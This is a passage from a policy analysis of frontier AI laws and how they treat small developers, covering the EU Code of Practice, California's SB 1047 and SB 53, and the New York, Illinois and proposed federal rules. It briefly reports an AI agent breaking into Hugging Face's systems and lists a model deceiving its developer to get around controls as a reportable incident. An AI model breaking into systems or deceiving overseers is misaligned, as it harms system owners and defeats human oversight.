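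### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, PPC Land reported. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. ACT | The App Association, which represents app developers, had raised a different objection while the Code was in its third draft, saying that small and medium-sized firms were "still being sidelined in practice".

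The official answer, which the law firm Paul, Weiss quotes, is that the Code helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, did not reply to Meta directly. In a statement published with the chapter, they described it as one voluntary way to comply and acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

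The Commission is formally right, since a company can refuse to sign the Code and comply in another way. But the Code is more specific than the Act. For instance, it expects independent outsiders to evaluate the most capable models. It may also influence companies that don't sign, if they compare their measures with the Code's. Meta's complaint therefore has some merit for developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It has much less for small providers, whose documentation form and copyright policy follow closely from duties in the Act.

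The chairs of the safety chapter worried that too many companies would have to follow it. They had drafted it for about five to 15 companies and warned that the threshold of 10^25 FLOP might soon cover far more than the most advanced models. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. The chairs urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures other than compute and give providers a fast way to contest the presumption of systemic risk.

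If the Commission does none of this, cheaper computing will bring ordinary mid-sized developers under rules meant for companies like Google, and being allowed to submit a shorter report will not help them much. Raising the threshold would help small firms more than any of the Code's easements, and it would reduce safety only slightly as long as the Commission still designates dangerous models below it.

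### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not penalise providers during the rules' first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes, have a model withdrawn and impose fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and they don't have to retrain those models.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The guidelines don't mention a lower maximum for small providers, as the high-risk rules do. In theory, a ten-person company that trains its own language model could face a fine several times its yearly budget, but this is unlikely because the Commission takes the circumstances into account.

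The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of requests, about safety, security and outside evaluation, went to developers that included some of the most advanced. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients, so it is unclear how many were small. But the recipients outnumber the Code's signatories, which suggests that the training summary is the duty most likely to bring a small provider to the AI Office's attention.

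No fine has become public. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026) that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine. That is especially likely for a startup with one product.

Some small firms want tougher enforcement against large developers. In July, days before the Commission's new powers began, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Digital SME Alliance, which had asked for a delay to the high-risk rules, complained that Europe's response "has been silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wanted regulators to concentrate on the few companies with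 the most capable models.

Small firms can also use the rules against their suppliers. The AI Office has opened a complaints channel for companies that build on other firms' models. If a supplier refuses to provide the documentation it owes, the company can report it to the Commission, but it has to give reasons, and dissatisfaction with the model is not enough.

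## California's vetoed bill SB 1047 and the startups' objections

SB 1047, a California bill written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have imposed heavier duties on frontier developers than the EU's law does, though only for much larger models. The legislature passed it in late August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Startup founders and their investors had campaigned against the bill all summer, although it would have exempted nearly all of them.

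### Which models and which duties

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, where that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A company that fine-tuned such a model would itself have counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

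The bill would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills many people or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million in damage, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

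The bill would also have required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, have a senior executive sign a yearly statement of compliance, and report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For the cheapest model the bill covered, the maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also sue for damages.

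SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing to train a covered model. The requirement applied to clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second, equal to 100,000 of the chips in the earlier examples. A startup renting a hundred chips would not have faced these checks.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what complying with the bill would have cost a developer. An audit and a yearly review are largely fixed costs, but the bill would have imposed them only on companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for one model. Startups could also have benefited from CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access, which the bill would have set up a group to plan if the legislature funded the work.

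### The campaign

The state Senate passed an early version in May by 32 votes to 1 (Fortune, 2024). The startup world reacted in June. Y Combinator, which funds and advises new companies, organised an open letter signed by more than 140 technology companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argued in its own letter that the bill would "stifle open-source AI". Its partner Anjney Midha told founders in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024) to call their representatives. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, claimed in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill discriminated against startup developers.

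Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", arguing that large companies have the lawyers and lobbyists to shape its definitions. But Google and Meta also objected to it, and Google wrote that it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* noted that no Big Tech company had publicly supported it. A company can still benefit from a rule it opposes, but the large companies' opposition makes it hard to believe that they designed this one.

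The critics' June letters also addressed drafts that were later amended. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amendments on 3 July, 19 August and 22 August.

### Would a startup have been covered?

SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered startups. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), Wiener answered that only large laboratories spend $100 million on training a model, and said he had added the $100 million condition to protect startups. Supporters of strict rules disliked the condition, and *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identified it as the change that severely weakened the bill.

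Wiener slightly overstated the case when he said the bill did not apply to startups. The bill had no headcount or revenue test, so a 30-person company with a rich investor would have had to meet every requirement if it trained a large enough model. Very few such companies existed in 2024, and they were building the models the bill was meant to regulate.

### Would it have answered for a model it fine-tuned?

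The startup in the earlier example, which fine-tunes a model on 100,000 legal contracts, uses 5.4 × 10^20 operations. The bill's fine-tuning limit was about 55,000 times higher, so the startup would have had no duties as a developer. The 30-billion-parameter model it started from was also too small for the bill to cover.

Midha objected mainly that the original developer would have had to answer for what others did with its model. He compared this to blaming a car maker for an accident in a car that the driver had modified. He was partly right, because developers would have had to test for dangerous modifications and take reasonable care that modified copies did not pose unreasonable risks. But the bill excluded harms that the developer's own work had not caused or materially enabled, and harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. Midha also said the June draft required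 developers to prove that nobody could ever misuse a model, but the bill did not require this.

This arrangement favoured small fine-tuners because it left the legal burden with the large supplier. Startups mostly make derivatives, so Chamber of Progress was wrong to argue that lighter treatment of derivatives helped big companies.

The final text was unclear about fine-tuned copies. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, though legislators probably meant the opposite. A copy that a startup had fine-tuned for $50,000 might then be neither a covered model nor a derivative, and it would be uncertain whether the original developer was responsible for it. Y Combinator's complaint about vague language was justified for this definition.

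### Would large laboratories have stopped releasing open models?

Y Combinator warned that the shutdown duty and the safety tests could amount to a ban on open-source AI. A developer cannot shut down copies of a model that others have downloaded, so a duty to do so would have ended open-source releases. Wiener said he had never intended this and had amended the bill to remove any doubt. The final text limits the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controls, so the objection to the shutdown duty was, at most, a fair reading of an earlier draft.

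The duty of care over derivatives was a more serious obstacle to open release, and it stayed in the bill. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot block a dangerous customer, as it could if it rented out the model. Removing safeguards also takes little training. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) reports that it took 19 hours of training to make an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2. A cautious lawyer at Meta could reasonably have advised keeping the largest models private, in which case startups that build on free models would have lost access to the best of them.

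This worry about an indirect effect was fair, though nobody can know whether the effect would have happened. It concerned only models above both thresholds. When Wiener wrote his reply in July 2024, no publicly released model had been trained with 10^26 operations, so every open model that startups were using then would have stayed available.

### The smaller claims

| Claim | Who made it | What the final text provided | Assessment |
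|---|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Y Combinator | No mention of perjury; an earlier draft punished only knowing lies to the state | Wrong, even about the earlier draft |
| Companies could escape by leaving California | Y Combinator, a16z | No exemption for developers based elsewhere | Wrong |
| Google's search algorithm could count as a frontier model | Y Combinator | Both the compute and the cost test had to be met | Wrong |
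| Nobody knows which costs count towards $100 million | a16z | Only computing, at average cloud prices | Partly fair |

On the last claim, Midha asked whether researchers' salaries and data purchases would count, which they would not. He also asked about earlier training runs, and the bill did not settle that. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that, without a standard method, it is still unclear which activities developers should count.

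A mid-sized company's coverage can depend on whether a regulator counts only the final training run or all experiments. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax, one of the smaller signatories of the Seoul commitments, spent $141 million on computing for research and development, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Final training runs made up about $32 million (22.6%) of MiniMax's spending and $27 million (12.3%) of Z.ai's. Both companies are far below the $100 million threshold if only the final runs count, but above it if a regulator attributes all their experiments to one model. A ten-person company would have been below the threshold either way.

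### Would a fixed threshold reach small firms in time?

Midha's best argument was that computing would become cheaper and training methods more efficient, so a threshold meant for the largest developers would "quickly expand to cover many more models".

His interviewer added that the bill would have treated an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s as a threat to national security. This confuses operations per second with total operations. A G4 performed roughly 10^9 operations a second, so it would have needed about three billion years to reach 10^26.

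The two trends in Midha's argument also have opposite effects, and only the first supports his conclusion. Cheaper computing lets more companies afford 10^26 operations, which brings them above the threshold, but more efficient training lets them build an equally capable model with fewer operations, which keeps them below it.

A projection credited to Scharre's think tank, the Center for a New American Security, shows the price of 10^26 operations falling from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. That averages about 28% a year, and the table applies this rate to the years in between.

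| Year | Price of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $155 million | 0.6 × 10^26 |
| 2025 | $112 million | 0.9 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | $81 million | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | $59 million | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | $43 million | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 2029 | $31 million | 3.2 × 10^26 |

Prices seem to have fallen at least this fast. At the €2 per chip-hour assumed earlier for the EU's rules, 10^26 operations would cost about €56 million, close to the projected price for 2027. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick said in early 2025 that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and used somewhat less than 10^26 operations. Both figures are uncertain, because the first depends on an assumed rental price and the second is a company's remark reported secondhand.

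The number of models above the 10^26 line has grown more slowly than forecasters expected. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. For 2030, the middle projection was over 200, with a range of 61 to 528. In May 2026, Epoch was still tracking only the three that CSIS listed.

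Part of the gap is probably due to missing data, because Epoch can count only models whose compute it can estimate, and developers do not always publish compute figures. Developers may also be using compute differently, since Maldonado observes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that much of the compute of newer reasoning models goes into answering each question rather than into training. The essay also cites Epoch's middle projection as a sign that the threshold is "on course" to capture a couple of hundred models, but does not give the range or the count so far.

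The forecasts also count models, while the startups were worried about companies. A few large developers releasing several models a year could account for most of the 200. Still, the predicted direction is plausible. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations and says that the compute of frontier runs grows about fivefold a year. After four more years at that rate, the largest run would be some 3,000 times the threshold of 10^26, and a run at the threshold would be far behind the frontier.

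### How the cost test answers this

If the bill had used only a compute threshold, it would have covered a startup that spent $31 million on one training run in 2029. The ten-person hiring firm could not afford that, but a well-funded developer of specialised models could.

SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million, so the test that was harder to meet set the effective threshold. On the projected prices, that was the compute test until about the end of 2025, because 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million. After that, the cost test would have exempted models just above 10^26 operations, and the effective threshold would have risen to about 3.2 × 10^26 by 2029 without any action by lawmakers. The fine-tuning rule worked the same way. By 2029, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $9 million, just under the rule's $10 million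 limit.

Midha dismissed the cost test as having "the same fundamental flaws" as the compute threshold. He was wrong about the effect of falling prices, which let smaller developers reach a compute threshold but don't push them over a $100 million cost threshold. He could have argued that more startups will raise enough money to spend $100 million on a model, as is already happening, but a company with that much money can afford an auditor.

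The bill would also have let a state agency change the compute thresholds every year from 2027, with the approval of a nine-member board that included one person from industry and one from the open-source community. The agency could not have changed the cost limits, which would have risen only with inflation. It could therefore have exempted expensive models that had become ordinary, but it could not have applied the bill to a cheap model that proved dangerous.

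### The governor's opposite worry

Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it covered too few models. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Scharre's figures support him. At the trends of early 2024, the cost of training a model to a given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, through better methods and cheaper chips. Matching a model that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost about $100,000 by 2029, which even the ten-person company could afford. The cost test that protected small firms would have exempted all such models. Early drafts of the bill also covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, but legislators removed that clause after technology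 companies objected.

If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, as Governor Newsom argued, the obvious remedy is to regulate small models too, but that would have burdened the startups that had asked for the veto. Newsom did not propose it. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a system, including whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. This was closer to Midha's position that lawmakers should regulate misuse and impose no liability on models. Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that rules on use come too late, because once a developer has built an unsafe system, nobody can enforce limits on everyone who uses it.

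Rules on use would also have cost most small companies, including the hiring firm, more than rules on models. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the focus on models and replaced the cost test with a revenue threshold.

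## Laws that exempt developers by revenue: California, New York, Illinois and the federal FRONTIER Act

Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that repeat most of its definitions, and much of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, repeats them too.

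Under the three state laws, a company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It is a "large frontier developer" if it also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also counts the revenue of any company that controls the developer or that the developer controls, so a 20-person frontier developer owned by a technology giant is classed as large.

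SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework covers ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. Each developer decides how much risk is too much. The law omits SB 1047's shutdown duty, compulsory audits and ban on releasing dangerous models. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while SB 1047's would have started at about $10 million for the cheapest model it covered.

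New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) was originally closer to SB 1047. Lawmakers amended it to match California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. They replaced a definition of large developers based on computing with the $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

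Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an outside auditor each year until 2028. No other state requires such audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

### What a smaller frontier developer still owes

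Some summaries leave out the companies that have a frontier model but less than $500 million in revenue. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* tells readers that New York's law covers only developers above the revenue line. The law firm ZwillGen correctly notes that parts of California's law apply to every frontier developer, and the text of the amended New York law has the same two levels. In all three states, a company with a 10^26 model and no revenue at all must:

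- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model;
- report critical safety incidents to the state;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.

The transparency report is short and gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. A model card, the description of a model that many developers already publish, is enough. Only large developers have to add summaries of their risk assessments.

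Critical safety incidents are rare by definition. They include the theft of model weights or a loss of control, but only if someone dies or is injured. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises catastrophic risk. A company has to monitor its models to notice such deception. The state laws don't require smaller developers to do this, and those that don't will have little to report.

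Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states require a report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. If a smaller developer skips its transparency report, the attorney general can't seek the fine in SB 53, and the same is true of the fines in the New York and Illinois laws. The smaller developer's duties are therefore close to voluntary, though the attorney general might still try to use a general consumer protection law.

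California's protection for whistleblowers has more force. Frontier developers of any size may not punish employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger to the authorities. An employee can sue and recover legal fees. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also forbids retaliation but lacks these rules on fees and proof. The amended New York act has no section on whistleblowers.

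California's legislators chose this light treatment to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the findings at the start of SB 53. They also acknowledged there that models from smaller companies may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions, but the legislature would have to pass any change.

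### Fine-tuning a frontier model

The startup in the earlier example, which fine-tunes a model on 100,000 legal contracts, has no duties under SB 53 even if the model it starts from was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The law counts only the computing that the company itself has used, or intends to use, to train the model, and the contract job uses roughly 1/185,000 of the threshold. New York's law has the same wording.

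Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act are slightly less clear. They define a frontier developer as one that trains a frontier model "using" computing power above the threshold, and they count the original training run towards a model's total. Someone could therefore argue that a startup that fine-tunes a model inherits the original developer's computing. This reading is strained, because the startup did not use that computing, but California's wording rules it out more plainly.

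### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. Their June discussion draft used the states' $500 million revenue threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The introduced bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the 10^26 threshold but sorts frontier developers into tiers by revenue and by spending on AI development, both over the previous 36 months. A company must meet the thresholds for both to reach a higher tier.

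| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency report, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, yearly registration and fee |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuous review by a licensed outside verifier |

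Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, welcomed this measure in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. He argued that tying coverage to substantial AI investment leaves startups free to build technology instead of dealing with red tape.

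That is true of almost all startups, but the bill is harsher than the state laws on a small company that does have a frontier model. Any frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. The state laws would not fine a laboratory with $80 million in yearly revenue, but under the bill it could owe up to $10 million, an eighth of that revenue, for a report that was ten days late.

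The bill also defines incidents more broadly. It would require developers to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control of the model, even if nobody was hurt. This would give the government much better information, but a small laboratory would also have to report an ordinary break-in by hackers within 72 hours.

The secretary of commerce could also issue an order suspending or restricting a frontier model on finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could affect small companies of every kind. Unless it stated otherwise, it would cover fine-tuned versions of the model and models later trained largely on the model's outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them. A startup that fine-tuned the model through its supplier's service would lose access, but it is less clear what would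 happen to one that had already downloaded the weights.

Customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 got no notice when the government blocked those models in June. The bill would require the secretary to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. It would also give the developer a hearing. Federal officials could not use any other power to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though they might still restrict it on other grounds, such as export controls.

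These procedures would help small customers less than the developer. The secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, which could last up to 45 days. The June block lasted less than 19 days, so customers might get no official explanation during a similar block.

### Four companies under four sets of rules

The table compares four companies. The fine-tuner is the legal startup described above. The small laboratory has a model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP and has had revenue of $80 million a year for the past three years. The middle company has a similar model, and over the same three years it had revenue of $700 million a year and spent $3 billion in total on AI. The giant has a frontier model and tens of billions of dollars in both revenue and AI spending.

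| | Startup that fine-tunes | Laboratory with $80 million | Laboratory with $700 million | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Nothing | Transparency report, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower rules; no state fine | Also a safety framework, published risk summaries and quarterly reports on internal use; fines up to $1 million | Same as the $700 million laboratory |
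| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nothing | Transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours; no state fine | Also a framework, risk summaries, quarterly reports, and registration and a fee; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | Same as the $700 million laboratory |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Nothing | As in New York, with whistleblower rules | As in New York, with whistleblower rules and a yearly audit; framework and audit from 2028 | Same as the $700 million laboratory |
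| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Nothing | Transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours; fines up to $1 million a day | Also a framework, yearly audit, registration, a fee and quarterly reports | Also a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months |

The small laboratory could move up a tier under the FRONTIER Act. Its revenue over three years is $240 million, so only its spending keeps it in the lowest tier. Training with 10^26 FLOP costs about $81 million in 2026, according to the projection used for SB 1047. If that run takes up 12% to 23% of the laboratory's computing budget, as at Z.ai and MiniMax, its total computing bill would be between $360 million and $660 million. Salaries and data, or a second model within the three years, could raise its total spending above $1 billion. It would then need a framework and an auditor, although its annual revenue is less than a sixth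 of the states' limit.

A laboratory with $700 million in annual revenue has the same duties as a much larger developer in California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act treats the two differently, because the laboratory's revenue of $2.1 billion over three years is well below the Act's $5 billion threshold.

### What compliance might cost

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the cost or staff time needed to comply with any of the four. The large figure in the debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Amazon. It estimated that the federal government would save about $600 billion by 2035 if federal law overrode state AI laws, which is known as preemption. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax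 revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and doesn't measure what any company would pay to comply.

The revenue threshold spares smaller developers a cost that would take a larger share of their revenue. As a rough estimate, suppose California's full duties required five full-time staff at $300,000 each, or $1.5 million a year. That would be 0.2% of revenue for the $700 million laboratory and 1.9% for the $80 million one. Neither would go bankrupt, but the smaller one might have only a few dozen researchers, and the five would probably come from among them.

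New York and Illinois also charge large developers a proportional share of the cost of running their laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not specify whether a share depends on a company's size. If an office to run the law cost $3 million a year and six developers split that equally, each would pay $500,000, which would burden the smallest of them most.

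Few companies would limit their growth to stay below $500 million in revenue, as French employers did to stay below 50 workers. The timing of the rules may cause more trouble. A developer that passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large developer under California's SB 53 on 1 January 2027, with no grace period. Illinois allows 90 days to arrange the audit, and the FRONTIER Act would allow 90 days for both the framework and the audit.

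### Revenue, spending or compute?

Midha of Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the tests in SB 1047 would cover more and more startups. The revenue threshold addresses much of that complaint, because cheaper chips can let a startup exceed 10^26 FLOP but can't raise its sales to $500 million. But the venture firm's interest differs somewhat from that of the ten-person hiring company, because it has also invested in developers of large models, such as Mistral, which could become frontier developers long before they have large revenues.

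Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can afford or how dangerous its models are. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion and sells nothing does not count as a large developer under California's law. It would also stay in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, despite that bill's spending test, because its revenue would be below $50 million. Congress could fix this by moving a company out of the lowest tier if it meets either the revenue test or the spending test, instead of requiring both. The cost would fall on heavily funded laboratories that have no products yet, which can afford a framework.

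According to SB 53, California wants definitions that are simple, that let a company tell early whether the law covers it, and that outsiders can check. Revenue for the previous calendar year does well on the first two criteria. AI spending over a rolling 36 months does worse, because a company could cross the threshold on the first day of any month and accountants could disagree about what counts. Outsiders can't easily check a private company's revenue, AI spending or compute.

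Some people would regulate companies instead of individual models. The argument is that severe risks depend on how a developer works, including how it secures its weights and uses new models internally before release. With a rule for companies, regulators also wouldn't have to decide how to treat each model that someone distils or fine-tunes. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball has drafted a federal statute that defines "AI-related research and development expenditure" for this kind of purpose. The definition includes staff, data and outside services but excludes general overheads.

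Ball's draft also treats one company as controlling another if it holds 25% or more of the other's voting rights, while SB 53 leaves "control" undefined. The difference could matter to a 30-person startup that sells a large stake to a technology giant. The giant's revenue could then count as the startup's own, which might make the startup a large frontier developer on the day it signs the deal.

The state laws regulate both models and companies. The size of a model decides whether a company is covered, but the safety framework and the quarterly reports on internal use concern the company. The FRONTIER Act goes further towards regulating companies, because it sets a developer's tier by its total spending on AI. Neither design puts heavy duties on a company that builds a very capable model cheaply. A spending test favours that company more openly than a revenue test, because it rewards a developer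 for spending less.

### The argument about a patchwork

Supporters of preemption argue that a patchwork of state laws favours large firms, which can afford lawyers to help them comply with all of them. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, made this case on a panel in Washington on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He expected inconsistent rules to be especially expensive for smaller businesses, and thought some services might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult.

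The White House has used the same argument. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump also presented a single national framework as a way to keep pace with China. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

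The argument that differing state laws burden small developers is weak for frontier safety rules. A startup without a frontier model is outside all three state laws, so the differences between them don't add to its compliance costs. A small frontier developer faces nearly identical definitions in each state. It can follow the 72-hour deadline in all three states, write one model card and send the same incident report to three offices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard. Skadden calls the laws an emerging patchwork, which is a fair description for large developers because they will have to register separately in New York and Illinois and arrange an audit for only one of those states.

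Small firms have a better case against the patchwork of rules on how people use AI. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and at most two of them were frontier safety laws. But the FRONTIER Act would leave most rules on use in place. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk. States could still regulate companies that deploy AI, protect minors, and set terms for their own purchases of AI.

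Schruers gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages, while other laws restrict the personal data they may collect to do it. This conflict is a real problem for a small company with a chatbot, and the FRONTIER Act would not resolve it, because the Act expressly allows states to keep their age verification rules.

The June draft would have gone further by stopping states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Trahan's office listed AB 2013, a California law on publishing summaries of training data, among the laws the draft would override, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). AB 2013 has no exemption for small firms, so preempting it would have helped some startups that train their own models. The July bill covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk, so AB 2013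 would probably survive.

### What preemption would take away

Opponents of preemption object that it would remove state protections before Congress has replaced them with anything as strong. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, told the panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. He has also argued that the president has no authority to cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department brought over it.

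Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told the panel that states were useful places to test different rules. He was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state borders to the federal government, but criticised a proposed three-year ban on state action. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. The June draft had a three-year limit, but the preemption clause in the July bill has no end date.

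The FRONTIER Act would replace the state frontier laws with its own duties, which are stricter than California's for large developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the bill's preemption clause. California's whistleblower rules would probably remain in force, because they fall outside the three areas the bill preempts.

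States would lose the most authority over small companies. The bill imposes duties only on developers above 10^26 FLOP, but its preemption clause covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. If a company trained a model with 10^25 FLOP that could help someone make a biological weapon, it would have no federal duties under the bill, and California could no longer pass the additional law that its legislators thought they might need.

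Under the federal FRONTIER Act, the new under secretary of commerce who would run the system could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This would keep the regulator from gradually extending the rules to smaller firms, but it also means only Congress could extend them if cheap models became dangerous.

### Finding enough auditors

Illinois requires audits, while California and New York do not. Audits are the most expensive of Illinois's additional duties, and few organisations can do them. An earlier version of California's SB 53 also required audits, but only from 2030, to give what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The final law dropped the requirement.

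Illinois will require audits two years sooner than that. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. These conditions make audits more useful but leave fewer possible auditors, since many people with the right skills work for the developers.

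At first, probably only a handful of companies will need an auditor, since the three models on Epoch AI's list above 10^26 FLOP come from two developers. A bigger concern is that if five much larger companies and one laboratory with $700 million in revenue all want a report by the same date, the laboratory may have to wait or pay more.

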